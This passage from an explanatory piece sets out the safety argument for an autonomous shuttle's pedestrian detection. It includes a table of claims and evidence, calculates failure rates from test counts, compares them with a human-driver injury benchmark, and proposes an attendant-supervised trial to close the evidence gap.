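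| A backup stops for people the network misses | A proof for stationary obstacles, and staged tests with moving dummies | A failed lidar, or a person too low for the guarantee |
| The shuttle detects poor sensor data | Tests in glare, fog and dirt | Gradual loss of contrast |
| Updates don't invalidate the evidence | Retests after each change, and reports from service | Parts of the software that interact in new ways |

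Whether the argument is strong enough depends on the failure rate it supports. Suppose the shuttle has to brake for 20 pedestrians an hour. The company tests the network on 3,000 such encounters without a miss, so it can claim that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. It then stages 300 encounters in which the network misses the person, and the backup stops the shuttle every time, so it can claim that the backup fails in fewer than one in 100 such cases. Together, these limits allow up to one failure in 100,000 encounters, or one in 5,000 hours.

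That isn't good enough. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers injure a pedestrian about once in 2.9 million miles, or once in some 194,000 hours at 15 miles an hour. If every failure caused an injury, the shuttle's tests would show only that its injury rate is no more than about 40 times the human rate. The shuttle may be much safer than this, but the company hasn't shown it.

The company could start with an attendant on board who can stop the shuttle. Ten shuttles running ten hours daily would meet 2,000 pedestrians a day, and in two months could cover the 120,000 encounters needed to close the gap. Whenever the backup brakes for someone the network missed, the company would record a miss without anyone getting hurt. Many of the pedestrians would be the same commuters in the same light, so the company would still need separate tests for rare cases.
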